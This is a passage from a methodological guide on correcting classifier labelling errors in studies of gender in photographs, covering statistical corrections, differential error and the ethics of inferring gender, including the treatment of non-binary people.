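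The precision version gives biased estimates when researchers reuse it on a collection with a different share of women, because precision depends on that share. Suppose a team measures precision on this year's photographs, with a classifier about as accurate as Pew's, and the true share of women rises by ten percentage points next year. The estimate would rise by only about five points, and a larger validation sample from this year would not correct the error. The recall version would capture nearly the whole rise, as long as the classifier recognised women and men as well as it did before. Meertens and colleagues therefore advise against using the precision version to follow a trend unless the team labels a new sample in each period.

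A researcher without a validation sample can still try a range of plausible values, as Edwards and colleagues suggest. Suppose a classifier labels a third of the faces "woman", and its recall for each gender is between 90% and 98%. The true share of women could be from 27% to 36%. A range that wide may be enough to show that men outnumber women, but not to measure a small change over time.

### Uncertainty from the validation sample

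A study with tens of thousands of faces has very little sampling error in $q$, but its recall figures usually come from a few hundred people. The margin of error has to include both. If the validation sample contains $n_w$ women and $n_m$ men, and the collection contains $N$ people, the variance of the corrected share is approximately

$$\frac{1}{(s+r-1)^2}\left[\frac{q(1-q)}{N} + \frac{p^2 s(1-s)}{n_w} + \frac{(1-p)^2 r(1-r)}{n_m}\right]$$

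The first term in the brackets comes from the collection, the second from the estimate of recall for women, and the third from the estimate of recall for men. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of the total.

For Pew's study, the first term alone gives a margin of about half a point. All three terms together give about three points, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the check. The corrected share of women is 35% ± 2.8 points, or 38% ± 3.4 points. The first range includes the original 33%, so Pew's claim that men appear "twice as often" as women could still be right. Men clearly outnumber women in both ranges.

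A small validation sample can make a correction almost useless. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 5.3% of 225 pregnant women tested positive for HIV, and the correction lowered the estimate to 2.4%. But the false positive rate was estimated from only 32 people without the virus, one of whom had tested positive. The corrected estimate had a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, which was larger than the estimate.

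Many published margins of error leave out this uncertainty. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) criticise the practice in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, a letter about COVID-19 surveys. CLEAM's intervals have the same weakness, because they treat recall as known exactly. In the eight tests of gender on StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin, the average interval contained the true share only five times, though a 95% interval should almost always contain it.

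The variance formula is itself an approximation, and *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that intervals based on it perform poorly. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data, is a practical alternative:

1. Draw photographs at random from the collection, putting each one back before the next draw, until the new set is as large as the original. Calculate $q$.
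2. Do the same with the validation sample, and calculate $s$ and $r$.
3. Put the three numbers into the formula and record the corrected share.
4. Repeat 10,000 times. The range that contains the middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval.

Researchers should draw whole photographs rather than single faces, because people in the same picture tend to be alike. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a similar procedure to estimate how often reviewers of a scientific paper make similar points, and drew whole papers for the same reason.

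Before relying on a correction, researchers should compare it with the simplest estimate, the share of women that coders found in the validation sample. If 629 of Pew's 998 randomly chosen faces were men, then 37% were women, with a margin of error of 3 points and no classifier involved. The recall version of the correction has a margin of 2.8 points, which is hardly better. The precision version has a margin of 2 points, about what coders alone would achieve with 2,200 faces.

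For the overall share, Pew's classifier saved coders from labelling about 1,200 faces, which would have cost about $150 at 12.5 cents each. It was more useful for the results by outlet and topic, because 998 labelled faces would have left too few in each group. If a better classifier had a recall of 98% for both women and men, the same 998 labels would give a margin of error of about one percentage point. Coders working alone would need to label roughly 9,000 faces to match that.

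## Comparing women and men when some labels are wrong

Researchers often want to compare women and men rather than count them, for example to learn whether women smile more often than men in campaign photographs. If the classifier's mistakes are unrelated to smiling, they make the gap look smaller than it is. If the classifier makes more mistakes on people who smile, the mistakes can exaggerate the gap, reverse it or create one that doesn't exist.

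### Errors that shrink a gap

Suppose 60% of the women and 50% of the men in a collection are smiling, and smiling doesn't affect how the classifier labels a face. If precision is 95% for both labels, then one in twenty of the people labelled "woman" is a man. The share of them who smile is 0.95 × 60% + 0.05 × 50% = 59.5%. By the same calculation, 50.5% of the people labelled "man" smile. The observed gap is 9 points, although the true gap is 10. In general,

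$$\text{observed gap} = \text{true gap} \times (\text{precision}_{\text{women}} + \text{precision}_{\text{men}} - 1)$$

Statisticians call this shrinkage attenuation. It depends on the share of women in the collection, because precision does:

| Share of women | Factor if recall is 95% for both | Factor if recall is 98% for both |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 30% | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| 20% | 0.81 | 0.92 |
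| 10% | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| 5% | 0.50 | 0.72 |

Suppose a classifier correctly labels 95% of women and 95% of men. In a group of 100 women and 900 men, it labels 95 women and 45 men as women. Nearly a third of the people labeled as women are men, so a true gap of 10 points between women and men appears as 6.7 points.

Mislabeling can make the gap between women and men look different in two collections when it is the same in both. Suppose women smile 10 percentage points more often than men in both entertainment and sports photographs, but make up half the people in the first collection and a tenth in the second. If 5% of women and 5% of men are mislabeled, the observed gaps would be 9 points and 6.7 points, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that sport narrows the difference.

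The simplest correction is to divide the observed gap by the factor, calculated from precision measured on a random sample of the same collection. The margin of error has to be divided by the same factor, so 6.7 ± 2 points becomes 10 ± 3. The correction therefore can't turn a gap that might be due to chance into a clear finding. Uncertainty about precision widens the margin further.

TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, point out that labelling errors can be relied on to make results more cautious only in simple cases, such as a comparison of averages with no other variables and errors unrelated to the outcome. Many researchers believe this is always true. Suppose the women in a collection are younger than the men and smile more, but age has no effect on smiling. If some gender labels are wrong, a person's age gives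 extra information about whether they are a woman. A regression, which estimates the effect of several variables at once, will then attribute part of the gender difference to age.

### Errors that create a gap

Differential errors, which depend on the outcome, do more harm. For example, a sample might contain 1,000 women and 1,000 men, with half of each group in suits. A classifier might label 20% of the women in suits as men and mislabel 2% of everyone else.

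| | In a suit | Not in a suit | Share in suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled "woman" | 410 | 500 | 45% |
| Labelled "man" | 590 | 500 | 54% |

The true gap is zero, but the labels show a gap of 9.1 points with a margin of error of 4.4 points. The classifier's accuracy is 93.5%, which most researchers would consider good. Dividing by the attenuation factor would raise the false gap to 10.3 points.

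Labelling errors are most likely to distort a comparison of women and men when the outcome is visible in the picture, such as clothing, pose or setting. The risk is lower, but still present, when the outcome is recorded elsewhere, such as the number of likes a photograph received. For example, blurred photographs may receive fewer likes and also be mislabelled more often.

To check for differential error, researchers can compare recall for people with and without the outcome in the validation sample. With 100 women in suits and 100 in other clothes, recall of about 80% and 98% would produce about 20 mistakes in the first group and 2 in the second, a difference that is easy to detect. Recall of 95% and 98% would produce about 5 mistakes and 2, which could easily be chance, yet it would create a false gap of about 1.5 points. A validation sample of this size is therefore large enough for a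 study that reports a gap of 20 points, but not for one that reports a gap of 2.

When the outcome has only two values, researchers can use the formula for simple shares to correct the share of women separately for each value. Among the people in suits, the classifier labels 41% "woman", and its recall is 80% for women and 98% for men. The corrected share is (0.41 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 50%. The corrected share among people without suits is also 50%, so the false gap disappears. Studies with several variables need a more general method.

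TeBlunthuis and colleagues found the same problem in real data, using text instead of photographs. They ran Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier, on 448,000 news-site comments that people had already rated for toxicity. It was 92% accurate but wrongly flagged comments as toxic more often when the writer mentioned their own race or ethnicity. Comments with more likes were slightly less toxic according to the classifier's labels, but the human ratings showed no detectable relationship. In another analysis of the same comments, the classifier's errors hid a relationship instead of creating a false one.

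### How often researchers correct for errors

TeBlunthuis and colleagues also reviewed 48 studies, published between 2013 and 2021, that used machine learning to classify text. Of these, 85% reported a measure such as precision or recall, but only 19% said that wrong labels might introduce measurement error, and only one study corrected for it.

Reporting a classifier's accuracy doesn't stop wrong labels from distorting the results. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) reports a simulation in which 90% of the labels were right, but the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time.

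Vision-language models add another source of variation, because researchers have to choose a model and write a prompt. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) report that such choices can change a language model's labels enough to produce false findings or hide real ones. A researcher who tries several prompts and keeps the one that gives the clearest gap between women and men may have picked the prompt whose errors exaggerate that gap. Methods for correcting the errors have improved, but Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026) still warn in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* that labels that appear highly accurate can bias an analysis.

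### The likelihood method

TeBlunthuis and colleagues propose a correction that they call maximum likelihood adjustment. It needs a validation sample and combines three models, each of which estimates a probability:

- The main model gives the probability of the outcome for a woman and for a man, which is what the researcher wants to know.
- The error model gives the probability that the classifier assigns a particular label, depending on the person's true gender, the outcome and any other variables.
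- The exposure model gives the probability that a person is a woman, depending on the other variables.

For people in the validation sample, the true gender is known and goes straight into the calculation. For everyone else, the method considers both possibilities. If $y$ is the outcome, $w$ the classifier's label, $x$ the true gender and $z$ the other variables, each of these people contributes

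$$\sum_{x \,\in\, \{\text{woman, man}\}} P(y \mid x, z)\; P(w \mid x, y, z)\; P(x \mid z)$$

A computer then searches for the values that make all the observed data most probable.

In the suits example, the classifier labels 590 people in suits "man", and 100 of them are women, so a person in this group has a 17% chance of being a woman. Among people without suits labelled "man", the chance is only 2%. The method works because it uses the validation sample to estimate a separate error rate for each group. If the researcher left the outcome out of the error model, the method would apply the same error rates to both groups and would probably leave a large false gap, as simple division does.

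TeBlunthuis and colleagues compared their method with several others on artificial data with known effects. They used between 1,000 and 10,000 cases, of which 100 to 400 had reference labels, and deliberately weak classifiers that were right 72% to 74% of the time.

| What the classifier measures | Are its errors related to the other variables? | Result if the errors are ignored | Methods that recovered the true effect |
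|---|---|---|---|
| Explanatory variable | No | Effect much too small | Likelihood, calibration, multiple imputation |
| Explanatory variable | Yes, to the outcome | Effect in the wrong direction | Likelihood, multiple imputation |
| Outcome | No | Biased | Likelihood |
| Outcome | Yes, to an explanatory variable | Strongly biased | Likelihood |

Calibration uses the validation sample to predict the true value from the classifier's label and other variables, and it assumes that errors are unrelated to the outcome. Multiple imputation fills in the missing reference labels many times with plausible values and combines the results.

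Gender is usually the explanatory variable in a comparison of women and men. It is the outcome if the researcher wants to predict which newspapers print pictures of women. Only the likelihood method worked in all four cases, and TeBlunthuis and colleagues have released an R package for it called misclassificationmodels.

Its main weakness is that it depends on a correct error model. If a classifier mislabels women in suits only when they also have short hair, an error model that omits hair length may not remove all the bias. The confidence intervals were also inaccurate in some simulations with few reference labels.

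Using the validation sample alone gave correct results in every simulation, but with wider margins of error. Adding the classifier's labels narrowed those margins less than one might expect when errors were differential. TeBlunthuis and colleagues therefore advise researchers to label some material by hand first and use a classifier only if the answer is still too uncertain.

### Design-based supervised learning

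Egami and colleagues developed a correction that does not require a model of the classifier's errors. They call it design-based supervised learning because it relies on how the researcher designs the sample for hand coding. The researcher must know each person's chance of being selected, and that chance must be above zero for everyone.

For each person, the method starts with a prediction $\hat{x}$, which is between 0 for "man" and 1 for "woman". If coders have labelled the person, it adds the error in the prediction, divided by the person's chance $\pi$ of selection:

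$$\tilde{x} = \hat{x} + \frac{R}{\pi}\,(x - \hat{x})$$

Here $x$ is the coders' label, and $R$ is 1 for people they labelled and 0 for everyone else.

Suppose a classifier gives each of 100 people a score of 0.9, but only 80 of them are women. The researcher picks 10 at random, so $\pi$ is 0.1, and the coders find 8 women and 2 men.

| | People | Value for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not coded | 90 | 0.9 | 81.0 |
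| Coded as women | 8 | 0.9 + 10 × 0.1 = 1.9 | 15.2 |
| Coded as men | 2 | 0.9 − 10 × 0.9 = −8.1 | −16.2 |
| All | 100 | | 80.0 |

A value of −8.1 cannot describe a person's gender, but the total is right. Each coded person stands in for ten people, so the method counts each error ten times. Another random sample might contain 7 women or 9, but these differences would average out over many samples.

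Researchers can use these corrected values directly in a regression if gender is the outcome, but not if it is the explanatory variable. In that case, values such as 1.9 and −8.1 would act like a very noisy measurement of gender and shrink the estimated gap. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) describes how to correct the regression's equations instead.

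In the simplest regression, $y = a + bx$, where $a$ is the average outcome for men and $b$ is the gap between women and men. The computer chooses $a$ and $b$ so that two totals over all the people equal zero. One is the total of the prediction errors, $y - a - bx$, and the other is the total of those errors multiplied by $x$. If $\psi(y, x)$ stands for one person's contribution to these totals, the corrected contribution is

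$$\psi(y, \hat{x}) + \frac{R}{\pi}\,\big[\psi(y, x) - \psi(y, \hat{x})\big]$$

In practice, the steps are:

1. Draw a random sample of people for coders to label, and record each person's chance of selection.
2. Use the coded people to train a model that predicts gender from the classifier's label, the outcome and any other variables. Train it on some of the coded people and apply it to the others in turn, so that nobody's own reference label affects their prediction.
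3. Calculate everyone's contribution to the equations using their predicted gender.
4. For the coded people, calculate the contribution again using the coders' label. Divide the difference by the chance of selection and add it.
5. Find the values of $a$ and $b$ that make the corrected totals zero.

With a two-valued outcome and no other variables, this amounts to correcting the counts of women with and without the outcome. Suppose coders label a random tenth of the 2,000 people in the suits example, and the researcher uses the classifier's label as the prediction. Among the coded people in suits, they should find about ten women labelled "man" and one man labelled "woman". The classifier therefore undercounts women in suits by about nine in this tenth, or about 90 in the whole collection, and adding 90 to its count of 410 gives 500. The errors among people without suits cancel out, so the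 count of women without suits stays at 500 and the gap falls to zero.

| Method | Average estimate of the gap | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's labels alone | 9.1 points | ±4.4 |
| 200 coded people alone | 0 | ±14 |
| Both, with the correction | 0 | ±8 |

The correction is safer than using the classifier alone and more precise than using the coded people alone. It would not be worth the effort here, because coders could label all 2,000 people for about $250. The correction is more useful for larger collections. If coders labeled 2,000 people out of a million, the corrected estimate would have a margin of about 2.2 points. Without the classifier, they would need to label about 8,000 people to get the same margin.

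A more accurate classifier narrows the margin of error, and so can keeping its probability for each category instead of only the most likely label. For language models, *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that this choice can substantially affect the precision of a corrected analysis.

Rister Portinari Maranca, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Measurement Errors of AI-Assisted Labeling in Image Analysis*, applied the method to images. They used it to study the visual features that make a protest appear violent, pictures the Black Lives Matter movement shared on Twitter, and American news coverage of migrant caravans. They found that ignoring even the small errors of highly accurate systems can cause substantial bias. A study of gender in news photographs could use the same procedure.

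The method fails if researchers code only the clearest faces or leave out people the face detector missed. If the sample is random, design-based supervised learning is the safer default, because a classifier's errors are hard to model correctly. The likelihood method is a useful check and may be more precise if its models are right. A large difference between the two results would suggest that one of those models is wrong.

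### Corrections without reference labels

Some recent methods need no reference labels at all, but they make stronger assumptions about the errors. Canen and Enamorado (2026), in *When Predictions Become Regressors*, proposed one in August 2026 that splits the data in two. Applied to photographs, it would work like this:

1. Divide the photographs at random into two halves.
2. For each photograph in one half, find the most similar photograph in the other.
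3. Run the classifier on both.
4. Use the score of the matching photograph as an instrument for the score of the original.

An instrument is a variable that is related to the true value but not to the error in measuring it. If $\hat{x}$ is a photograph's own score and $\hat{x}'$ the score of its match, the estimated effect on the outcome $y$ is

$$b = \frac{\text{cov}(\hat{x}', y)}{\text{cov}(\hat{x}', \hat{x})}$$

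where cov, the covariance, measures how closely two variables move together. The two scores resemble each other because the photographs do. If their errors are independent, those errors have no effect on either covariance in a large enough collection.

Canen and Enamorado tested the method on artificial documents in which the true effect was −2. With 20,000 documents and a moderate amount of error, the uncorrected estimate was typically wrong by 0.68 and the corrected one by 0.17. When all the documents shared the same source of error, the typical errors were 1.01 and 0.92, so the correction helped very little.

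Canen and Enamorado also reanalysed a study of more than 544,000 speeches in German state parliaments between 1991 and 2020. The original researchers had used software to measure how closely each speech resembled those women usually give, and found that speeches resembling women's received less applause, especially when the speaker was a man. The correction changed the coefficient for applause from −0.100 to −0.138, an increase of 38% in magnitude. Canen and Enamorado write that the effect grew by 50% to 100% for most outcomes, but most of the increases in their table are between 33% and 61%.

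The method suits a continuous measure like that one much better than a two-category gender label, because it assumes that errors average zero whatever the true value is. Errors in a two-category label can't average zero in this way, because every mislabeled woman is coded as a man and vice versa. If recall is 95% for both women and men, the method divides the true gap by 0.90, turning 10 points into 11.1 points, even when the errors are independent.

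Independence is also doubtful. If a classifier tends to label short-haired women as men, it will probably mislabel both the original photograph and its closest match. Canen and Enamorado acknowledge that using one pretrained model for both halves can violate their assumption.

Egami and Shin propose another method, designed for categories, that compares labels from at least three sources. Three classifiers with two labels each can produce eight patterns of answers, such as "woman, woman, man". The shares of these patterns must add up to 100%, so only seven of them are independent. There are also seven unknowns, which are the share of women and each classifier's recall for women and for men, so a computer can usually solve for them.

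This calculation assumes that the classifiers make mistakes independently once the researcher has accounted for measured features such as image quality, which may not be true of classifiers trained on the same faces. Egami and Shin suggest using models from different families and including human coders who can't see the models' labels. With a fourth source of labels, researchers can test the assumption, though passing the test doesn't prove that it holds. If they have serious doubts, Egami and Shin recommend collecting some reference labels. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025) give economists similar advice in *Large Language Models*. Gender labels cost a few cents each, so few studies of photographs have a good reason not to collect some for reference.

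### When the reference labels are wrong

The likelihood method and design-based supervised learning both treat the reference labels as correct. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) argues that human labels are measurements too, and that their errors can come from ambiguous material, a coder's habits or momentary lapses. Adding coders reduces error from lapses but not from a mistake that most coders make.

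Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, ran simulations with a true effect of 1. They applied the standard correction using the majority vote of two coders who tended to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. The estimates were too low by at least 0.4, and none of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value.

One solution is to have an expert review a random part of the coded sample, with a higher chance of review when the coders disagree. The method uses the expert's labels to correct the coders', then uses the corrected labels to correct the classifier's. In simulations, this removed nearly all the bias. In most tests, the typical error was 10% to 17% smaller than when using the expert's labels alone.

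Chew and Williams warn that their method can't guarantee that the expert's labels capture what the researcher meant to study. No statistical correction can turn perceived gender into gender identity. Suppose coders in the suits example take 10% of the women in suits for men and make no other mistakes. A perfect correction would reproduce their judgements, with suits on 47% of "women" and 52% of "men". That 5-point gap is correct for a study of how viewers see the people in the photographs, but wrong for a study of what women and men choose to wear, where the true gap is zero.

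Methods without reference labels have the same problem, though it is less obvious. If three classifiers all rely on hair length, the hidden category that best explains their agreement may be closer to "long-haired" than to "woman".

For a study of gender identity, researchers could ask a random subset of the people whose photographs were coded how they describe their gender, and use the answers instead of an expert's labels. But if women in suits reply less often than other women, the chances of having a reference label no longer match those the researchers set, and the correction can introduce a new bias.

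## Handling people whom two categories do not fit

The usual corrections for wrong labels assume that everyone in a photograph is either a woman or a man. Researchers therefore cannot use a validation sample with only those two labels to count the non-binary people a classifier has mislabelled. Transgender women and men fit the two categories, but at least some classifiers have mislabelled them far more often than they have mislabelled other people.

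### A test with seven Instagram hashtags

In *How Computers See Gender*, Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019) tested classifiers on photographs of people who had described their own gender. They collected 350 public Instagram photographs for each of seven hashtags (2,450 in total) and destroyed them after the analysis. Three of the hashtags were #nonbinary, #genderqueer and #agender (having no gender). Every photograph showed a single clear face, at least three-quarters visible, so the conditions were favourable for the classifiers.

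Researchers ran photographs through services from Amazon, Clarifai, IBM and Microsoft. They counted "female" as correct for photographs tagged #woman or #transwoman, and "male" as correct for those tagged #man or #transman.

| Recall in 2019 | Amazon | Clarifai | IBM | Microsoft | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| #woman | 99.4% | 95.1% | 98.6% | 100% | 98.3% |
| #man | 95.4% | 98.3% | 97.4% | 99.4% | 97.6% |
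| #transwoman | 90.6% | 77.4% | 94.3% | 87.1% | 87.3% |
| #transman | 61.7% | 76.0% | 71.4% | 72.8% | 70.5% |
| #nonbinary, #genderqueer, #agender | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

None of the services had a label that could be right for these people, so the researchers knew without measuring that the result would be zero. The other gaps are too large to be due to chance, since 350 photographs give a margin of error of about 5 points for a recall of 70.5%.

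Microsoft's result for #woman covers only 100 photographs, while every other result in the table covers 350, and Scheuerman and colleagues do not explain why. They used 100 posts per hashtag for a separate analysis, so the two samples may have been mixed up. The smaller sample hardly affects the average, which would be 97.7% without Microsoft. They also name Microsoft as the most accurate service for #transman, although their table shows that Clarifai was.

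Hashtags are better evidence of gender identity than a coder's guess, but they are imperfect reference labels. Many posts carried two or more of the seven hashtags. A man who used #man may be transgender, and someone who used #transman may also be non-binary, so "male" is not clearly the right label. Transgender people who mention being transgender under a photograph may also look different from those who don't. The 70.5% recall for #transman is therefore a poor estimate of recall for transgender men in, for example, press photographs.

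The researchers did not ask people to label the same pictures, so the test can't show whether software does worse than strangers. One transgender woman wrote that after she had spent an hour getting ready, someone in a shop called her "sir". Three of the four services labelled her photograph male. That label is wrong for her identity, but in a study of perceived gender it might have matched what many viewers saw.

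The evidence suggests that a score near the threshold is unlikely to identify non-binary people. Clarifai scored a photograph of a young woman beside a statue 0.500002 for female and 0.49997 for male. All the classifiers labelled a genderqueer person "female", although the caption included a request that readers not use "girl" or "she".

These results describe software from 2019. Getting a current figure requires testing the current model on people who have stated their gender.

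Errors like these make little difference to a simple count of women and men. Suppose a collection of 10,000 people includes 25 transgender women, 25 transgender men and 100 non-binary people. At the average rates in the table, software would label about three of the transgender women as men and seven of the transgender men as women, adding four to the count of women. Even if it labelled all 100 non-binary people as women, the share of women would rise by only one percentage point. But the published result would not show that the collection included any non-binary people.

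### The case against inferring gender

Critics such as Keyes (2018), in *The Misgendering Machines*, object to misgendering, to erasure and to the idea that gender is visible at all. Keyes reviewed papers by developers of gender classifiers, as well as 12 papers by researchers who had used one, mostly to study social media. None of these 12 mentioned transgender people or discussed how the software defined gender. One cited the software's own average confidence, 95%, as evidence that it was reliable.

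Misgendering harms people most obviously when they find out about it. Keyes cites research that links it to lower self-esteem and a stronger sense of stigma. Keyes also describes proposed uses of gender classification, such as a billboard that would advertise dresses to anyone it classified as female, including a transgender man.

For *Gender Recognition or Gender Reductionism?* (2018), Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham interviewed 13 transgender people, three of whom worked in technology, about how they would feel if software misgendered them. Seven thought it would be worse than being misgendered by a person, three thought it would be the same and three thought it would be better. Some of the seven said that a computer's classification would seem more objective, or that they could correct a person but not a machine. Those who thought it would be better tended to see the mistake as a sign that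 the machine was stupid.

The scenarios were hypothetical and concerned marketing, security and robots. People in a news photograph rarely learn how a research team labelled them, so this objection is weaker against a study that publishes only totals. One participant suggested putting the effort into understanding how gender exists in the world, which is close to what social scientists want from classifiers. Hamidi and colleagues do not demand an end to gender recognition, but they ask designers to tell people that software may gender them and to let them opt out, which a study of press photographs can't easily do.

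The objection about erasure applies fully to research. Keyes points out that a researcher whose tool returns two genders will end up with a study in which only two exist. Rasmussen, Maier and colleagues (2019), in *The Nonbinary Fraction*, found this pattern in their own field, astronomy, in studies of who gets telescope time, whose papers other astronomers cite and who asks questions at conferences. Most of these studies inferred gender from first names, and some turned to photographs when the name was ambiguous. The studies either misclassified non-binary astronomers or threw out their data.

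Some of those studies acknowledged non-binary people but left them out for "lack of statistical significance". Strauss, Borges and colleagues (2020), in *Nonbinary Systems*, reply that between 0.5% and 13% of space scientists identify as non-binary. The 0.5% figure comes from a 2020 staff survey at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. The 13% figure comes from a feedback survey at one conference and is unlikely to hold for the whole profession. Two other surveys, from 2018 and 2019, each found 1.1%.

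They are right about the statistics even if the true share is close to 1%. Statistical significance applies to comparisons, not to groups of people. If 10 of 1,000 randomly chosen scientists say they are non-binary, a researcher can report that the true share is probably between about 0.5% and 1.8%. Ten people are too few to compare salaries precisely, but that is no reason to leave them out of the head count.

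The deepest disagreement is over whether gender can be seen. Keyes argues that a person's own knowledge settles their gender, so an inclusive system for assigning it without consent is a "contradiction in terms", however many transgender faces the training set contains. This argument is decisive against any study that presents its labels as people's gender identities, but weaker against one that claims only to record what viewers perceive and keeps to that claim. Researchers don't always keep to it. Keyes quotes a 2009 paper in which the researchers found a picture tagged "female" and remarked that they suspected it showed a man in a wig.

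Keyes also rejects the defence that every algorithm makes some mistakes. Keyes calls it discrimination when the mistakes fall mainly on one small group that is already treated the same way elsewhere.

### What is lost by leaving gender out

If researchers stopped recording gender, inequality between women and men would be harder to demonstrate. Scheuerman and colleagues, who are among the critics, also warn that ignoring gender in a dataset can entrench gender bias. In an encyclopedia entry, *Gender Recognition Technology* (2021), Scheuerman and Brubaker add that removing identity from an algorithm may not be the fairest solution. They point to software that predicts reoffending, which can be biased against Black people even when its training data omit race.

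The critics argue that researchers should collect gender data by asking people for it. Rasmussen and colleagues still want statistics on gender in astronomy, but only from people who volunteer the information, and they want interviews and testimony to carry more weight alongside the numbers. An observatory can ask everyone who applies for telescope time. The importance of inequality doesn't justify a university guessing its employees' gender from staff portraits when it could send them a questionnaire.

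Researchers cannot, however, send a questionnaire to the bystanders in ten years of news photographs, so the realistic choice is between perceived gender and no figure at all. The case for counting is much stronger there. Pew Research Center's finding that men appear about twice as often as women would still hold if one person in a hundred turned out to be non-binary. The finding is about people whom viewers take for women and men, and researchers can describe it that way without losing anything.

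### A third label for software

Developers could also add "non-binary" to the labels a classifier can assign. *Gender Classification and Bias Mitigation in Facial Images* (Wu, Protopapas and colleagues, 2020) did this using about 2,000 pictures of 67 public figures from a Wikipedia list of people with non-binary identities. The study combined these with pictures of women and men from a second collection and retrained an existing network. In the test, the best model correctly labelled 92.0% of the pictures of non-binary people, 90.0% of those of men and 88.7% of those of women.

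The result is weak evidence that non-binary people look different from others. The data included about 30 pictures of each of 67 people, and the paper reports the split between training and test sets by picture, not by person. The same person could therefore appear in both sets, and the network may have learned to recognise individuals. All the non-binary pictures also came from one collection and all the others from another, so differences between the collections could have helped the network classify them. The three people shown as examples are drag performers, whose publicity photographs are not typical.

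Even a classifier that really did find 90% of non-binary people would not be good enough, because they are rare in most collections. Suppose it also wrongly labelled 5% of everyone else as non-binary. In the test by Wu and colleagues, the best model mislabelled about 80 of 750 pictures of women and men, so its false positive rate was about 5% if half of those mistakes were "non-binary" labels.

In a collection of 10,000 people, of whom 1% are non-binary, the classifier finds 90 of the 100 non-binary people. It also labels 495 of the other 9,900 non-binary. Of the 585 people with the label, only 90 belong there:

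$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.90}{0.01 \times 0.90 + 0.99 \times 0.05} \approx 15\%$$

| True share of non-binary people | Share of "non-binary" labels that are correct |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 13% | 73% |
| 40% | 92% |

The last row is close to the test set that Wu and colleagues used, in which 40% of the pictures showed non-binary people. A classifier that looks excellent on that test set would be wrong about five of every six people it labelled non-binary in an ordinary collection.

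The Rogan–Gladen correction can't make the total reliable. The classifier labels 5.85% of the collection non-binary, and with the right error rates the formula gives the true figure of 1%. But if the researcher assumed a false positive rate of 4%, the estimate would be 2.2%, and at 6% it would be negative. Measuring that rate to within 0.2 points would take self-reports from about 45,600 people. A researcher with that many self-reports could estimate the share of non-binary people directly, without the classifier.

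### Other ways to record gender

The remaining options do not use a machine to guess who is non-binary, but most of them leave researchers unable to learn anything about non-binary people as a group.

| Method | What it records | What a study can conclude about non-binary people |
|---|---|---|
| An "unclear" option | Whether viewers can tell | Nothing about their number |
| Femininity and masculinity scales | How a person looks to viewers | Nothing about identity, though people who look both feminine and masculine remain visible in the data |
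| Labels for visible features | Beards, dresses, make-up | Nothing separate, but the study counts them on the same terms as everyone else |
| Comparing groups of images | How alike the pictures are | Nothing, and nobody receives a gender label |
| Self-description by a random subsample | Gender identity | Their share of the collection and, with enough replies, how they compare with women and men |

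"Unclear" is the easiest category to add, and it suits studies of perceived gender. Researchers must not treat it as a synonym for non-binary, because many non-binary people look unambiguously like women or men to a stranger, and most of the faces that Jofre and colleagues' student coders could not label belonged to babies and young children. Coders should not have a "non-binary" option either, because they cannot see anyone's identity. Guilbeault and colleagues gave the coders they hired that option. It helps to offer two versions of "unclear" instead, one for a person who is too blurred or hidden to judge and one for a person who is plainly visible but ambiguous.

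Unclear cases should stay in the results. If coders label 400 people as women and 540 as men but can't place another 60, women make up 42.6% of those with a label. Their share of all 1,000 people could be anywhere from 40% to 46%, depending on how the 60 would have been divided, and reporting that range is more honest than dropping the 60 people.

Rating scales keep more detail than two categories. Magliozzi and colleagues devised two scales from 0 to 6, one for femininity and one for masculinity, which distinguish someone who looks both very feminine and very masculine from someone who looks neither. A single scale from masculine to feminine, which Wu and colleagues propose as a next step, would put both people in the middle. Researchers should also keep the individual ratings, because an average can hide disagreement between coders. If half the coders rate a face 0 for femininity and half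 rate it 6, the average is 3, the same as if everyone had rated it 3.

Scheuerman and colleagues would prefer software to label features such as beards, make-up and dresses rather than gender. They note that a cosmetics company would learn more from a label for make-up than from one for women, because people of every gender wear make-up. Feature labels are also enough for some research, such as a study of how dress codes have relaxed in company portraits, which can count ties without deciding who is a man. But these labels can't show whether women have become more common in the portraits, and a researcher who treats a beard as "man" and a dress as "woman" is again sorting people into two categories.

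Ready-made feature labels can also reintroduce gender. The labels that Scheuerman and colleagues collected from IBM included "women's shorts" and "muscle man", and Microsoft's service labelled one woman in a red dress both "woman" and "man". A team that wants gender-neutral labels will probably have to write its own.

It is also possible to compare sets of pictures without labelling anyone. Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues did this in *Stable Bias* (2023), a study of three text-to-image systems:

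1. They asked each system for portraits of people at work, varying the words for gender and ethnicity in the prompt. The gender words included "non-binary".
2. They used other software to turn each portrait into a list of numbers and grouped similar portraits into clusters.
3. They asked for portraits of people in many different occupations and found the cluster that each one most resembled.

If most of the portraits for an occupation fall into clusters that came mainly from prompts for white men, the system shows a narrow range of people in that occupation. The researchers never had to decide the gender of a person who doesn't exist. But an image generator produced the "non-binary" portraits in response to a word, and the result may be a stereotype, so they are not evidence of what non-binary people look like.

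Real photographs do not come with prompts. A social scientist could still compare the lists of numbers for a newspaper's business and sports pages, and shuffle the pictures between the two sets many times to see whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. It certainly would be, because the sets differ in irrelevant ways, such as the grass in the background of sports photographs. Cropping to the face removes some of these differences, but to find out whether gender explains the rest, someone has to label at least a sample.

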